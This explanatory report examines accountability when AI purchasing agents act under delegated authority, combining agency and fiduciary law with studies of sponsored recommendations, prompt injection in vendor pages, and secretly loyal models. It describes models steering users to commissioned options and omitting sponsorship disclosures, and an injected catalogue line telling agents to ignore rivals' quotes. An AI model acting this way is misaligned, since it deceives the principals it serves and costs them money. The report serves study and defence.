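# Accountability of AI agents acting under delegated authority

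## What goes wrong when an AI agent uses its authority for someone else?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as browsers, accounts and payment systems. It is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. People and organisations give agents delegated authority, which is the power to act for them within limits of task, amount, time or purpose. Whoever delegates is the principal, and the agent should serve the principal's interests. But an agent can stay within every limit and still serve someone else, and the transaction then looks ordinary to the principal and to anyone who reads the log.

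The question became practical in January 2025, when OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, which ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a browser. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) begins with that release and asks how far agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, can guide the use of such software. Companies have since begun using agents to deal with other people. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that dispute bills and cancel subscriptions by phone, and extends the pattern to procurement agents that negotiate with vendors. *Flowr* (2026) describes an ordering agent for supermarket chains that chooses between suppliers based on quality history, delivery reliability and price, which used to take procurement staff a lot of effort. The agent then shows its draft orders to a person for approval.

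### A purchasing agent and a 2% commission

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent may choose among approved suppliers and place orders of up to $10,000 without asking anyone. Supplier X quotes $9,600 for a part the agent needs, and another approved supplier offers an equal part for $9,400. The agent orders from X, and X pays someone 2% of the price, or $192. Nobody has told the manufacturer about the payment.

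The manufacturer has paid $200 too much. After the commission, X keeps $9,408, which is $8 more than its rival would have charged. In effect, the manufacturer has funded the commission, and X has won a sale it should have lost.

Small losses can add up when an agent repeats the same mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a procurement agent can spend up to 50,000 Indian rupees per order. A vendor's catalogue page contains text instructing any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent then buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the overpayment would total about 333,000 rupees.

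*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. They observe that it involves the company that deploys the software, which computer scientists tend to leave out when they think about agents.

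The manufacturer's case involves at least four parties besides the software. The manufacturer is the principal. The developer trained the underlying model, and the deployer turned it into a purchasing agent and offers or runs that agent, though one company may fill both roles. X is the outside supplier. An undisclosed beneficiary is someone other than the principal whose interests the agent's acts advance without the principal's knowledge. Whoever collects the $192 is one, and so is X, to the extent that it wins orders through a preference the manufacturer doesn't know about. The recipient of the commission might be the deployer, one of the manufacturer's employees or someone unconnected to either, and each would have a different way of influencing the agent's decision.

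Unlike a corrupt human buyer, the agent itself receives nothing. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. He adds that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, so an agent with no interests of its own may still fail to serve its user's interests.

### Ability, permission and purpose

The agent's login lets it order anything the ordering system accepts, but the manufacturer permits it to order only from approved suppliers and to spend at most $10,000. The manufacturer gave this permission so that the agent would get parts on the best terms for the manufacturer. The agent was able and permitted to place the order with X, but the order doesn't serve that purpose.

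Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, which governs people who hold power over the affairs of others. Frankel wrote in 1983 that a fiduciary is able to use delegated power for more purposes than he is allowed to. She was writing about trustees and money managers, but the same is true of the purchasing agent.

Principals can seldom limit an agent's power to what its purpose requires. Frankel attributes this to cost in *fiduciary duties*, her entry in a dictionary of economics and law. A client can tell someone who holds money in escrow precisely what to do with it, but cannot do the same for an investment manager, because the right decision depends on circumstances that have not yet arisen. The client therefore gives the manager broad power, which the manager can use for their own benefit or a third party's as easily as for the client's. Watching every decision would often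 cost more than the service is worth.

A purchasing agent falls between the escrow holder and the investment manager. The manufacturer could tell it to always take the lowest quote. That would stop the order to X, but it would also stop the agent from paying $200 more for a part that arrives a week earlier. Such judgements are the reason to use an agent instead of a short script.

Computer systems widen the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what its principal meant, because they store permissions but mostly leave out purposes. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, points out that a credential can certify a whole class of actions but omit the conditions and purposes that came with the original grant. A system can then comply with its credential while doing something the principal didn't intend.

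The phrase "within its authority" is therefore ambiguous. An engineer usually means that the settings allowed the act, while a lawyer may mean something narrower. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) the UK Supreme Court rejected the older view that an agent who defrauds the principal merely misuses authority. It reasoned that actual authority, which is what the principal has in fact conferred, extends only to honest acts in pursuit of the principal's interests. The principal may still have to honour the deal because of apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believed that the agent had the power to make it. A human buyer who took X's commission would thus have acted within the settings but outside actual authority, and X could hardly claim an innocent outsider's protection, because it paid the commission. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*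 (2026) draws a similar line for software, arguing that an agent that scrapes training data for its model provider while working for a user has overstepped the delegation and wronged the user.

### Why permission checks let the order through

Checks on a purchasing agent typically examine the order. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes two. In the first, an agent is about to place a $45,000 order with a verified supplier, and the system suspends the order and alerts a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold. In the second, an agent is about to contact a supplier missing from the registry, and the system redirects it to a verified one. A $9,600 order from an approved supplier would pass both checks.

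More rules of the same type would not help, because each one approves or rejects a request based only on the agent, action, supplier and amount. Suppose an agent places two orders with supplier X, each for $9,600. In the first, the agent rightly pays more for X's part because it arrives a week before the rival's. In the second, the parts are equal and X is paying a commission. A rule of this type must treat both orders the same way because the facts it checks are identical. A check that could distinguish them would need the quotes the agent passed over and ideally a record of the commission, neither of which appears in the request.

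*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "task-purpose binding" for part of what is missing, which is a record in the agent's credential of which user task justifies a given tool call. Several proposals try to supply it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats each delegation as a kind of contract that defines who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) uses the example of Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each tool call serves the user's specified goal, to show that a valid permission is different from a valid task.

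A check of that kind should catch an agent that a malicious web page has diverted to an unrelated task. It does less against X, because buying the part from X does serve the goal of buying the part. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) has the same limit. It defines intent by the content of the user's request, as a classifier or parser interprets it, and deliberately excludes the user's unobservable state of mind. The manufacturer asked for a part without specifying who should profit from the choice of seller.

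Companies use more than access rules to control their purchasing systems. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions approval layers, cost-verification databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off. A price database would probably flag a vendor who charges 20% above the market. But X charges about 2% more than its rival, which a reviewer could easily put down to ordinary variation between quotes. A manager who signs off on the order without seeing the other quote sees an approved supplier and a plausible price.

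### Four cases that look similar

An agent that placed a $12,000 order would have exceeded its permissions, and the manufacturer could show this by comparing the order with the limit. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery and spends $150. If the overspend counts as beyond the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the $50 difference. X stayed within its limit, so the accuser needs other evidence of wrongdoing.

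An honest error can cost the manufacturer the same $200. If the agent had failed to load the $9,400 quote, it would have ordered from X even without a commission. Riedl and Desai call such failures the errant tool problem, and their examples include a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The remedy is better software or a refund. Riedl and Desai also describe a case that is harder to classify, in which an agent buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent picked up in training. The agent has not malfunctioned, and nobody has paid for the preference. They think the agent still falls short of the loyalty the law expects of a human agent, and they leave open whether the company that trained or deployed it would be liable.

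A principal can also knowingly accept a conflict of interest. Suppose the deployer offers its agent at a discount and explains that it collects 2% from certain suppliers, including X, and that this affects the ranking. If the manufacturer signs on those terms, the $192 is part of what it pays for the service. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of American law, sets conditions for such consent. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Frankel likewise requires clear notice that the client can no longer rely on the fiduciary in this matter, and enough information for the client to decide alone.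 A line in the terms of service saying that "partners may compensate us" would probably fail both tests, since it omits the suppliers, the rate and the payment's effect on the choice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies the idea to conversational assistants, whose designers should disclose a conflict, eliminate it or have the assistant decline to advise.

The phrase "undisclosed principal" causes a different confusion, because in agency law it describes nearly the reverse of the secret commission. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) defines a principal as undisclosed when the third party does not know that the agent is acting for anyone. If the purchasing agent ordered in the deployer's name and never mentioned the manufacturer, the manufacturer would be the undisclosed principal, and X would not know that the agent was acting for it. With the secret commission, X knows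 about the arrangement and the manufacturer does not. Some research on AI models with hidden loyalties adds to the confusion by using "principal" for the party the model secretly serves, who is the undisclosed beneficiary.

### What an accuser has to show

Anyone who alleges that the agent served an undisclosed beneficiary therefore has to show that someone other than the manufacturer benefited, that the benefit influenced the choice of X, and that the manufacturer had not agreed to it.

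Benefit has to mean more than the sale itself, since every supplier gains from every order. The $192 would be enough, but the record of it is probably in X's accounts and the recipient's, which the manufacturer has no right to inspect. A benefit may also be something other than money, such as data or a favour in a later deal.

It is harder to show that the arrangement influenced the agent. Suppose X pays a consultant 2% on every sale it makes to anyone, and the agent chose X because it misread the rival's delivery date. The consultant gained and the manufacturer didn't know about the commission, but the commission had no effect on the order. To prove influence, the accuser must show that the agent would have bought from the other supplier without the arrangement. The $200 gap is a reason for suspicion, but one order can't prove it either way. With a human buyer, people infer a motive from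 the money he received. Software isn't paid, so any link between the commission and the order has to run through the agent's instructions, its training or the material it read.

The law does not always require an accuser to prove that a benefit changed the agent's decision. The American Law Institute's rule against taking a material benefit from a third party has no such requirement, and Frankel notes that fiduciaries must give up ill-gotten profits even when the client has lost nothing. Those rules suit cases where the agent keeps the commission. Proof of influence matters much more when the money goes to someone else, who may owe the manufacturer no duty.

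The absence of consent is usually the easiest part to prove, because real disclosure leaves a contract or a message. Kolt notes that under the common law the agent must show that it disclosed enough. If courts applied the same rule to deployers, once a manufacturer had proved the payment and its influence, the deployer would have to produce the document in which the manufacturer agreed.

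## Who can the undisclosed beneficiary be, and how does the influence get in?

Several people could have made the agent favour X. The deployer could have done it to earn revenue, or an employee of the manufacturer could have done it for a private payment. An outsider could have planted text for the agent to find, and someone with access to the model's training could have given it a lasting loyalty. The agent may also lean towards suppliers like X without anyone having done anything to cause it. The order looks the same in every case, but different people know about the influence and the evidence is in different places.

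### The company behind the agent

The deployer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request and that the user normally doesn't see. One line asking the agent to prefer "partner suppliers" could be enough to favour X. The deployer could also leave the model alone and have the supplier search tool list partners first. Either way, the manufacturer wouldn't know what the deployer did or what X pays. The evidence would be in the deployer's files, such as old versions of the system prompt, the ranking code and the commission contract. The developer could instead reward the model during training for choosing paying suppliers, in which case the evidence would be in the developer's training records.

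Amazon's business gives its shopping agent a conflict of this kind, although nobody has shown that the agent steers users. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes "Buy for Me", a feature Amazon introduced in April 2025 that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, an agent that uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy products. Amazon has a reason to keep shoppers in its app, and it could steer recommendations towards its advertising partners. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't claim that it does, but they object that users have no information about how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others, or whether margins and advertising deals affect its recommendations. Users therefore can't tell whether the conflict has harmed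 them.

Advertising next to a chatbot's answer is less worrying than a paid preference inside the answer. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot. The auditors found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the response, separate from the text the model generates. A purchasing agent can't separate advertising from its output in this way, because its output is an order.

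### What models do when a sponsor is involved

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families behave when their instructions favour a company over the user. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, and the system prompt suggested that it prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and drew the sponsors at random so that a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

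Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Customers who appeared well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for customers who appeared poor.

Wu and colleagues also varied the commission rate and the customer's wealth to see what drove the choice. They modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂, where c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored flight, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend sponsors, β its response to the customer's loss and γ its response to the company's gain. Almost all the models had a moderate to high baseline, and most responded to the customer's loss.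 Their response to the commission was less consistent, perhaps because some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the frequency.

The formula suggests that a large company may get less protection than a traveller. The middle term is −0.35β for someone with $2,000 who would lose $700 on the sponsored flight, but only −0.00002β for a manufacturer with $10 million that would lose $200. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested wealth only up to $200,000. But if a model treats $200 as trivial to its principal, the loss would do little to counter an instruction to favour X.

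In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a named airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and concealed the price in 21%. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest rates of sponsored recommendations in the first experiment, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight in the second, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, so checking the replies for lies would not have revealed these omissions.

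Instructions to put the customer first shifted most models in the customer's favour, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two OpenAI models from the original group. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. Adding a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation reduced the rates to 1.0% and 0%. A manufacturer could also ask for a table, and one showing $9,400 next to $9,600 would make the order to X hard to justify. But this works only if both quotes reach the agent, and the deployer's search tool might leave out the rival's.

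In some tests, the sponsored option could do real harm. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders and had a user in financial distress ask them for advice. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so in the original study, which suggests developers can train models to refuse at least the worst requests of this kind.

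*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the original study shows only that models follow instructions and gives no evidence that ChatGPT or Grok steers its users. It also objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one. Both points are fair, and the study's rates don't measure what commercial products do. But the manufacturer's problem is that a model may follow instructions the manufacturer can't see. The parts in the manufacturer's example are also equal, so the cheaper one is better.

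A manager who approves each order provides some protection, but the agent can influence the manager too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models. They secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
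|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone made little difference, while an instruction to persuade nearly tripled the rate. Labels and a warning reduced it, but the reduction could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues asked people to choose by taste, and a purchasing manager comparing two quotes for equal parts should be harder to influence. A manager who sees only the agent's recommendation is much closer to the position of the people in the study.

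### An employee with access to the settings

The manufacturer's own staff may be able to edit the agent's instructions, its list of suppliers or the weight it gives to price. Suppose the purchasing manager collects the $192. He adds a rule that the agent should prefer suppliers with ten years of on-time deliveries, knowing that only X qualifies. The rule sounds sensible, and the agent applies it because the manager has the right to configure the agent. The manager and X know about the payment, but the deployer and the developer don't.

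Models are designed to give such instructions a lot of weight. Maier and colleagues point out that the system prompt has a privileged position in current chat models, and cite a proposal to rank it explicitly above the user's requests. If the manager can edit the system prompt, the model may follow his rule over a colleague's later request for the best deal.

*The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment on a similar kind of manipulation, using a system that retrieves documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading sources for it to find and added system-prompt instructions to reframe what it retrieved. Decision accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. Because the experiment combined both kinds of manipulation, these figures don't isolate the effect of the system prompt. The experiment also used a synthetic task, not a workplace with a corrupt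 employee. But the manager in the example could change the system prompt without understanding machine learning, as long as he had permission to edit a text field.

A history of changes to the settings would show when the rule was added and from which account, but not who was responsible if the whole department shares one administrator account. The rule mentions neither X nor a payment, so an investigator would have to find out why the manager wanted it and compare its date with the dates of X's payments, as in an ordinary corruption investigation.

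### Text that an outsider leaves for the agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a price quote, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The vendor catalogue with a hidden line about a rival's quotes was an example. The attacker doesn't need an account with the manufacturer or access to the model, because the agent already has permission to buy.

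Computer scientists call a version of this problem the confused deputy, a name the programmer Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. He described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file where it would write debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the user's request.

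The usual remedy is to tie each permission to the request it serves. A user who names an output file must also supply the right to write to it, so the compiler would have failed when it tried to write to the billing file for someone without that right. This remedy would help with some attacks on a purchasing agent. Text on X's website could not make the agent send X the manufacturer's confidential price list, because X has no right to that list. But the remedy wouldn't stop the agent from placing the order with X, because the manufacturer did permit that. A language model also receives the manufacturer's request and the supplier's page as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and information.

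Sellers have a strong incentive to try this. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites earlier work in which crafted web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers did the same, recommendation rates fell for all products. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports a similar pattern among brands that optimised their marketing text for language models. Once every brand used the same strategy, the gain almost disappeared, but a brand that did not use it received no recommendations. An honest supplier may therefore feel it has to do the same.

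A seller may not need a hidden instruction, because ordinary sales talk can also sway an agent. Buecheler and colleagues showed models two matched products, added one sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six types of wording won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset that advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. X charges about 2.1% more than its rival, so a line such as "our best-selling model" might have been enough to win the order, though the effect may be weaker for industrial parts than for the headphones and coffee machines tested.

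Marketplaces also have interests of their own. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) distinguish a marketplace that attacks an agent from one that works as designed but benefits when users buy something other than the best product for them. They built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents tasks that each had a single best product. Agents from five model families bought that product in 78.6% of runs when the marketplace was neutral. The rate fell to 17.3% when the researchers added eight common selling practices, including sponsored placement and prices that rise late in the purchase.

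Newer models did better, but their rates still fell substantially. With little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. With more reasoning and a catalogue of over 2,000 products, it fell from 90.0% to zero, because in all 50 runs it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product. Combining all eight practices is a harsh test, but sponsored placement alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the general store from 100% to 63.3%.

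Agents don't always favour a sponsored product. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a study by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents penalised items with a "Sponsored" label and rewarded items the platform endorsed. Li and colleagues combined the label with a prominent position, which may explain the difference. If agents penalise the label, platforms and sellers have a reason to leave it off.

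Many ads in the tools that agents call have no sponsored label. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Ads on these servers seem to be rare. The researchers found evidence of them on only 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%), though they couldn't examine almost 160,000 servers that require a login.

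Ad links can help an investigator because many contain an affiliate code that identifies who earns the commission. Injected text may leave less evidence, since whoever planted it can delete it after the order. Investigators then need a copy of what the agent read at the time. They also should not assume that X wrote the text. A consultant who earns 2% on every sale X makes would have the same motive, and X might not know the text existed.

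### A loyalty put in during training

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds to the definition that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

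Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. At the narrow end, a specific trigger activates the loyalty, while at the broad end the model looks for opportunities to act on it in everything it does. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed action to whatever it judges would help.

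A purchasing agent with a narrow loyalty to supplier X might choose X whenever it quotes for one particular part, and otherwise behave normally. One with a broad loyalty might write specifications that only X can meet, ask rivals for quotes too late, or play down X's delays in a report. A rule against overpaying could catch the narrow loyalty, but an agent with the broad one could help X without ever choosing a higher quote.

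Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits that check only inputs and outputs miss them. The obstacle for X is access. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes who might tamper with a model, including states, insiders at a developer and terrorists. States have money and skilled hackers, while insiders have legitimate access to training systems but risk prosecution. A parts supplier hoping for more orders fits none of these profiles. Paying a commission is far easier than corrupting a model, and anyone who did corrupt one would probably want more than 2% of a $9,600 order.

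The person who planted the loyalty would know about it, but the developer as a company might not, and the deployer and the manufacturer almost certainly wouldn't. Evidence could survive in the training data, in records of who changed the training process, and in the model itself.

### Are secret loyalties easier to defend against than accidents?

Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties give defenders a starting point that accidental misalignment from training does not, because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor can list likely beneficiaries and test whether the model treats each one differently from comparable parties. With accidental misalignment, nobody chose the goal, so the auditor has no obvious list to test.

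Loyalties also seem easier to deal with than accidental faults for other reasons. Someone who corrupts one developer's model has probably not reached its competitors' models, so the manufacturer could give the same quotes to another developer's model and look for disagreement. An accidental fault is more likely to appear in both models, since developers use similar training methods. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person who planted it, the developer can dismiss that person and retrain the model. Fixing an accidental fault doesn't stop the next round of training from producing another.

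Defenders have better tools against secret loyalties than against accidents, but those tools don't guarantee success. The argument is weaker for a purchasing agent than for, say, a model in military use, because any supplier could be the beneficiary of a purchase, while few states might want to sabotage a given army. Comparing models also produces false alarms, since two honest models can disagree about whether delivery a week earlier is worth $200. A capable state might corrupt several developers' models, and a developer can't dismiss a foreign government. If one developer gets far ahead of the rest, there may be no second model good enough to check its model.

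### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

One commercial model has behaved in a way that resembles a secret loyalty. In July 2025 people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Kwon and colleagues mention the behaviour as one reason to take secret loyalties seriously. On xAI's account, however, it wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose. Users would have seen the same answers either way, so an investigator would need to know what the model's trainers intended, and the best evidence of that is in xAI's own records.

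### A leaning that nobody intended

Models can also develop preferences that nobody chose. Chu and Hou asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time, but a rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars for a competitor was enough to remove that preference. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly ranked AI-related options first when asked for advice.

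The order of information also affects what models choose. Buecheler and colleagues found that models too often choose the first option they are shown. Li and colleagues found that the order in which a user states preferences can have a similar effect. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences and varied which came first. Of the products it had looked at, the model bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

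X might therefore have won the order because its name is better known or because it came first in the list. X would still be an undisclosed beneficiary, but nobody would have arranged the preference, and the consultant's 2% would be a coincidence. The brand preference that Chu and Hou measured was fragile and might not survive a visible $200 price difference. An investigator would find no sign of the preference in the contracts or the instructions and could detect it only by running many similar decisions.

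An unintended bias can become deliberate. Suppose the deployer tests its agent, discovers that it favours whichever supplier is listed first, and then sells the first position to X. The model hasn't changed, but the deployer now knows about the bias and profits from it. Even if the deployer sold nothing, keeping quiet after such a test would be hard to call an accident. When the deployer learned of the bias could therefore matter as much as how it arose.

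| Route | How X could win the order | Who knows | Did anyone intend it? | Where a trace would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's or deployer's commercial interest | The system prompt, the ranking or the model's training favours suppliers that pay commission | The company and usually X | Yes | System prompt versions, ranking code, training records, commission contracts and payments |
| Employee's private gain | An employee adds a rule or changes a setting that favours X | The employee and X | Yes | History of settings, account logins, payments to the employee |
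| Outsider's text | The agent follows an instruction hidden in a page or document | Whoever planted the text, who may not be X | Yes | Saved copies of what the agent read, affiliate codes in links |
| Secret loyalty | Someone has trained the model to advance X's interests | Whoever planted it and perhaps X | Yes | Training data, records of changes to training, the model's internals |
| Unintended leaning | The model prefers well-known names or the first option it sees | Possibly nobody | No, unless someone discovers it and exploits it | A pattern across many decisions, and any test results the developer or deployer kept |

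## What does the law demand of an agent who stays within their authority?

Courts have mostly answered this question for people, so suppose the manufacturer employs a human buyer under the same limits as the AI agent. He places the same order with X, and X pays him the $192. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat the law of human agents as a specification of harms that software should avoid. They find that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks two ideas central to that law, the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest. They wouldn't apply the law directly to software, and whether software can owe legal duties is a separate question.

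### The duty of loyalty

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Under American law, an agent must generally act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency. Kleinberger (2011) explains that lawyers argue about whether someone is an "agent" because the label has consequences such as this duty. The duty applies to every order the buyer places, including those well under $10,000.

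More specific rules follow from the general one. The buyer breaks the rule against taking benefits from third parties when he accepts the $192. If he were secretly working as X's sales representative, he would also break the rule against dealing with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, even if X paid him nothing extra for this order. Other rules forbid him to help the manufacturer's competitors, or to use the manufacturer's property or confidential information for his own purposes or anyone else's. He would break the rule on confidential information by showing X the rival's quote.

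Suppose X pays the $192 to the buyer's brother and the buyer gets nothing. The rule against acquiring a benefit doesn't clearly apply, but the buyer still breaches the general duty if he chose X to benefit his brother.

English law reaches a similar position by treating anyone who undertakes to act for another in a relationship of trust as a fiduciary. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) describes two rules that protect the fiduciary's duty of "single-minded loyalty". Fiduciaries must not put themselves where their own interests may conflict with their duty, and they must not profit from their position. The principal can release them from either rule by giving informed consent. The court also quotes an influential statement by the judge Peter Millett that a fiduciary may not act for the benefit of a third person without such consent, which would cover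 the payment to the brother.

These rules are strict because courts doubt they can find out what went on in an agent's mind. In *Shipway v Broadwood* (1899), a seller had promised money to a veterinary surgeon acting for the purchaser. The English Court of Appeal refused to ask whether the promise had influenced him, and Lord Justice Chitty thought it would be "almost impossible" to tell. If a court finds that the buying agent was secretly paid, it can therefore hold him liable without deciding why he chose X.

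### What counts as informed consent

The buyer could have kept the $192 honestly if he had told the manufacturer about it and the manufacturer had agreed. Under the American conditions for consent described earlier, an agent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated it already knows or doesn't want to know. A manufacturer that tells its buyer to keep whatever suppliers give him, and not to report the details, may therefore have no grounds to complain later that he didn't report them. The buyer must still deal fairly with the manufacturer.

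In English law, whether an agent must disclose the size of a commission can depend on whether that size is normal. In *Imperial Mercantile Credit Association v Coleman* (1873), a company director who was also a stockbroker told his fellow directors that he would earn a commission on a transaction, but not that it was much larger than a stockbroker's usual commission. The House of Lords found the disclosure inadequate. In *Anangel* (1990), shipowners knew that shipbuilders were paying the naval architect who negotiated on the owners' behalf, but not how much. The owners lost because the amounts were ordinary and hadn't affected the price of the ships. Similarly, the manufacturer might have given valid consent without seeing the figure if it knew that X paid buyers a commission and 2% was normal in the trade. It probably wouldn't have done so if the normal rate was 0.2%.

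A vague warning about commission is not enough. In *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), a couple borrowed £8,000 through a broker after signing a document saying that the lender paid brokers commission "in certain circumstances". The lender paid their broker £240. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the warning meant the commission was not secret, so the couple could not sue for bribery under the common law. It still awarded them compensation under equity, a separate body of English law that governs trusts and fiduciaries.

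In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court rejected this halfway position. Both bodies of law now require disclosure of all material facts, and whoever paid or received the commission has to prove that disclosure. The lenders objected that a payer can't control whether the principal's consent is fully informed. X could make the same objection, since it might have relied on the buyer to tell his employer. X would be safer telling the manufacturer directly.

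### Powers used for the wrong purpose

The rules about profit apply to the buyer because X paid him. They are less useful if nobody paid him and he used his power for his own ends, such as keeping a struggling local supplier in business. A broad duty of loyalty might cover this, and English law also has an older rule against using a power within its terms but for the wrong purpose.

The rule began with family property. Suppose a settlement lets a father divide a fund among his children as he chooses. He gives it all to one daughter, who has agreed to pass half to his business partner. He has followed the wording, because she is one of his children, but he has used the power to benefit someone outside the family. Lawyers call this a fraud on a power. In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), a Privy Council appeal from Jersey, Lord Parker explained that "fraud" here means using a power for a purpose, or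 with an intention, that the document creating it did not justify. The holder need not be dishonest.

Section 171(b) of the UK Companies Act 2006 applies the same idea to company directors, who may use their powers only for the purposes for which they received them. Judges had already developed this rule. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council, two shareholders who together held 55% of a company were blocking a takeover by Howard Smith. The directors issued Howard Smith enough new shares to reduce the two to a minority. The company's rules let the directors issue shares, the company needed money, and the judges accepted that the directors weren't seeking personal gain. The Privy Council still ruled the share issue invalid because the directors' main purpose was to shift control.

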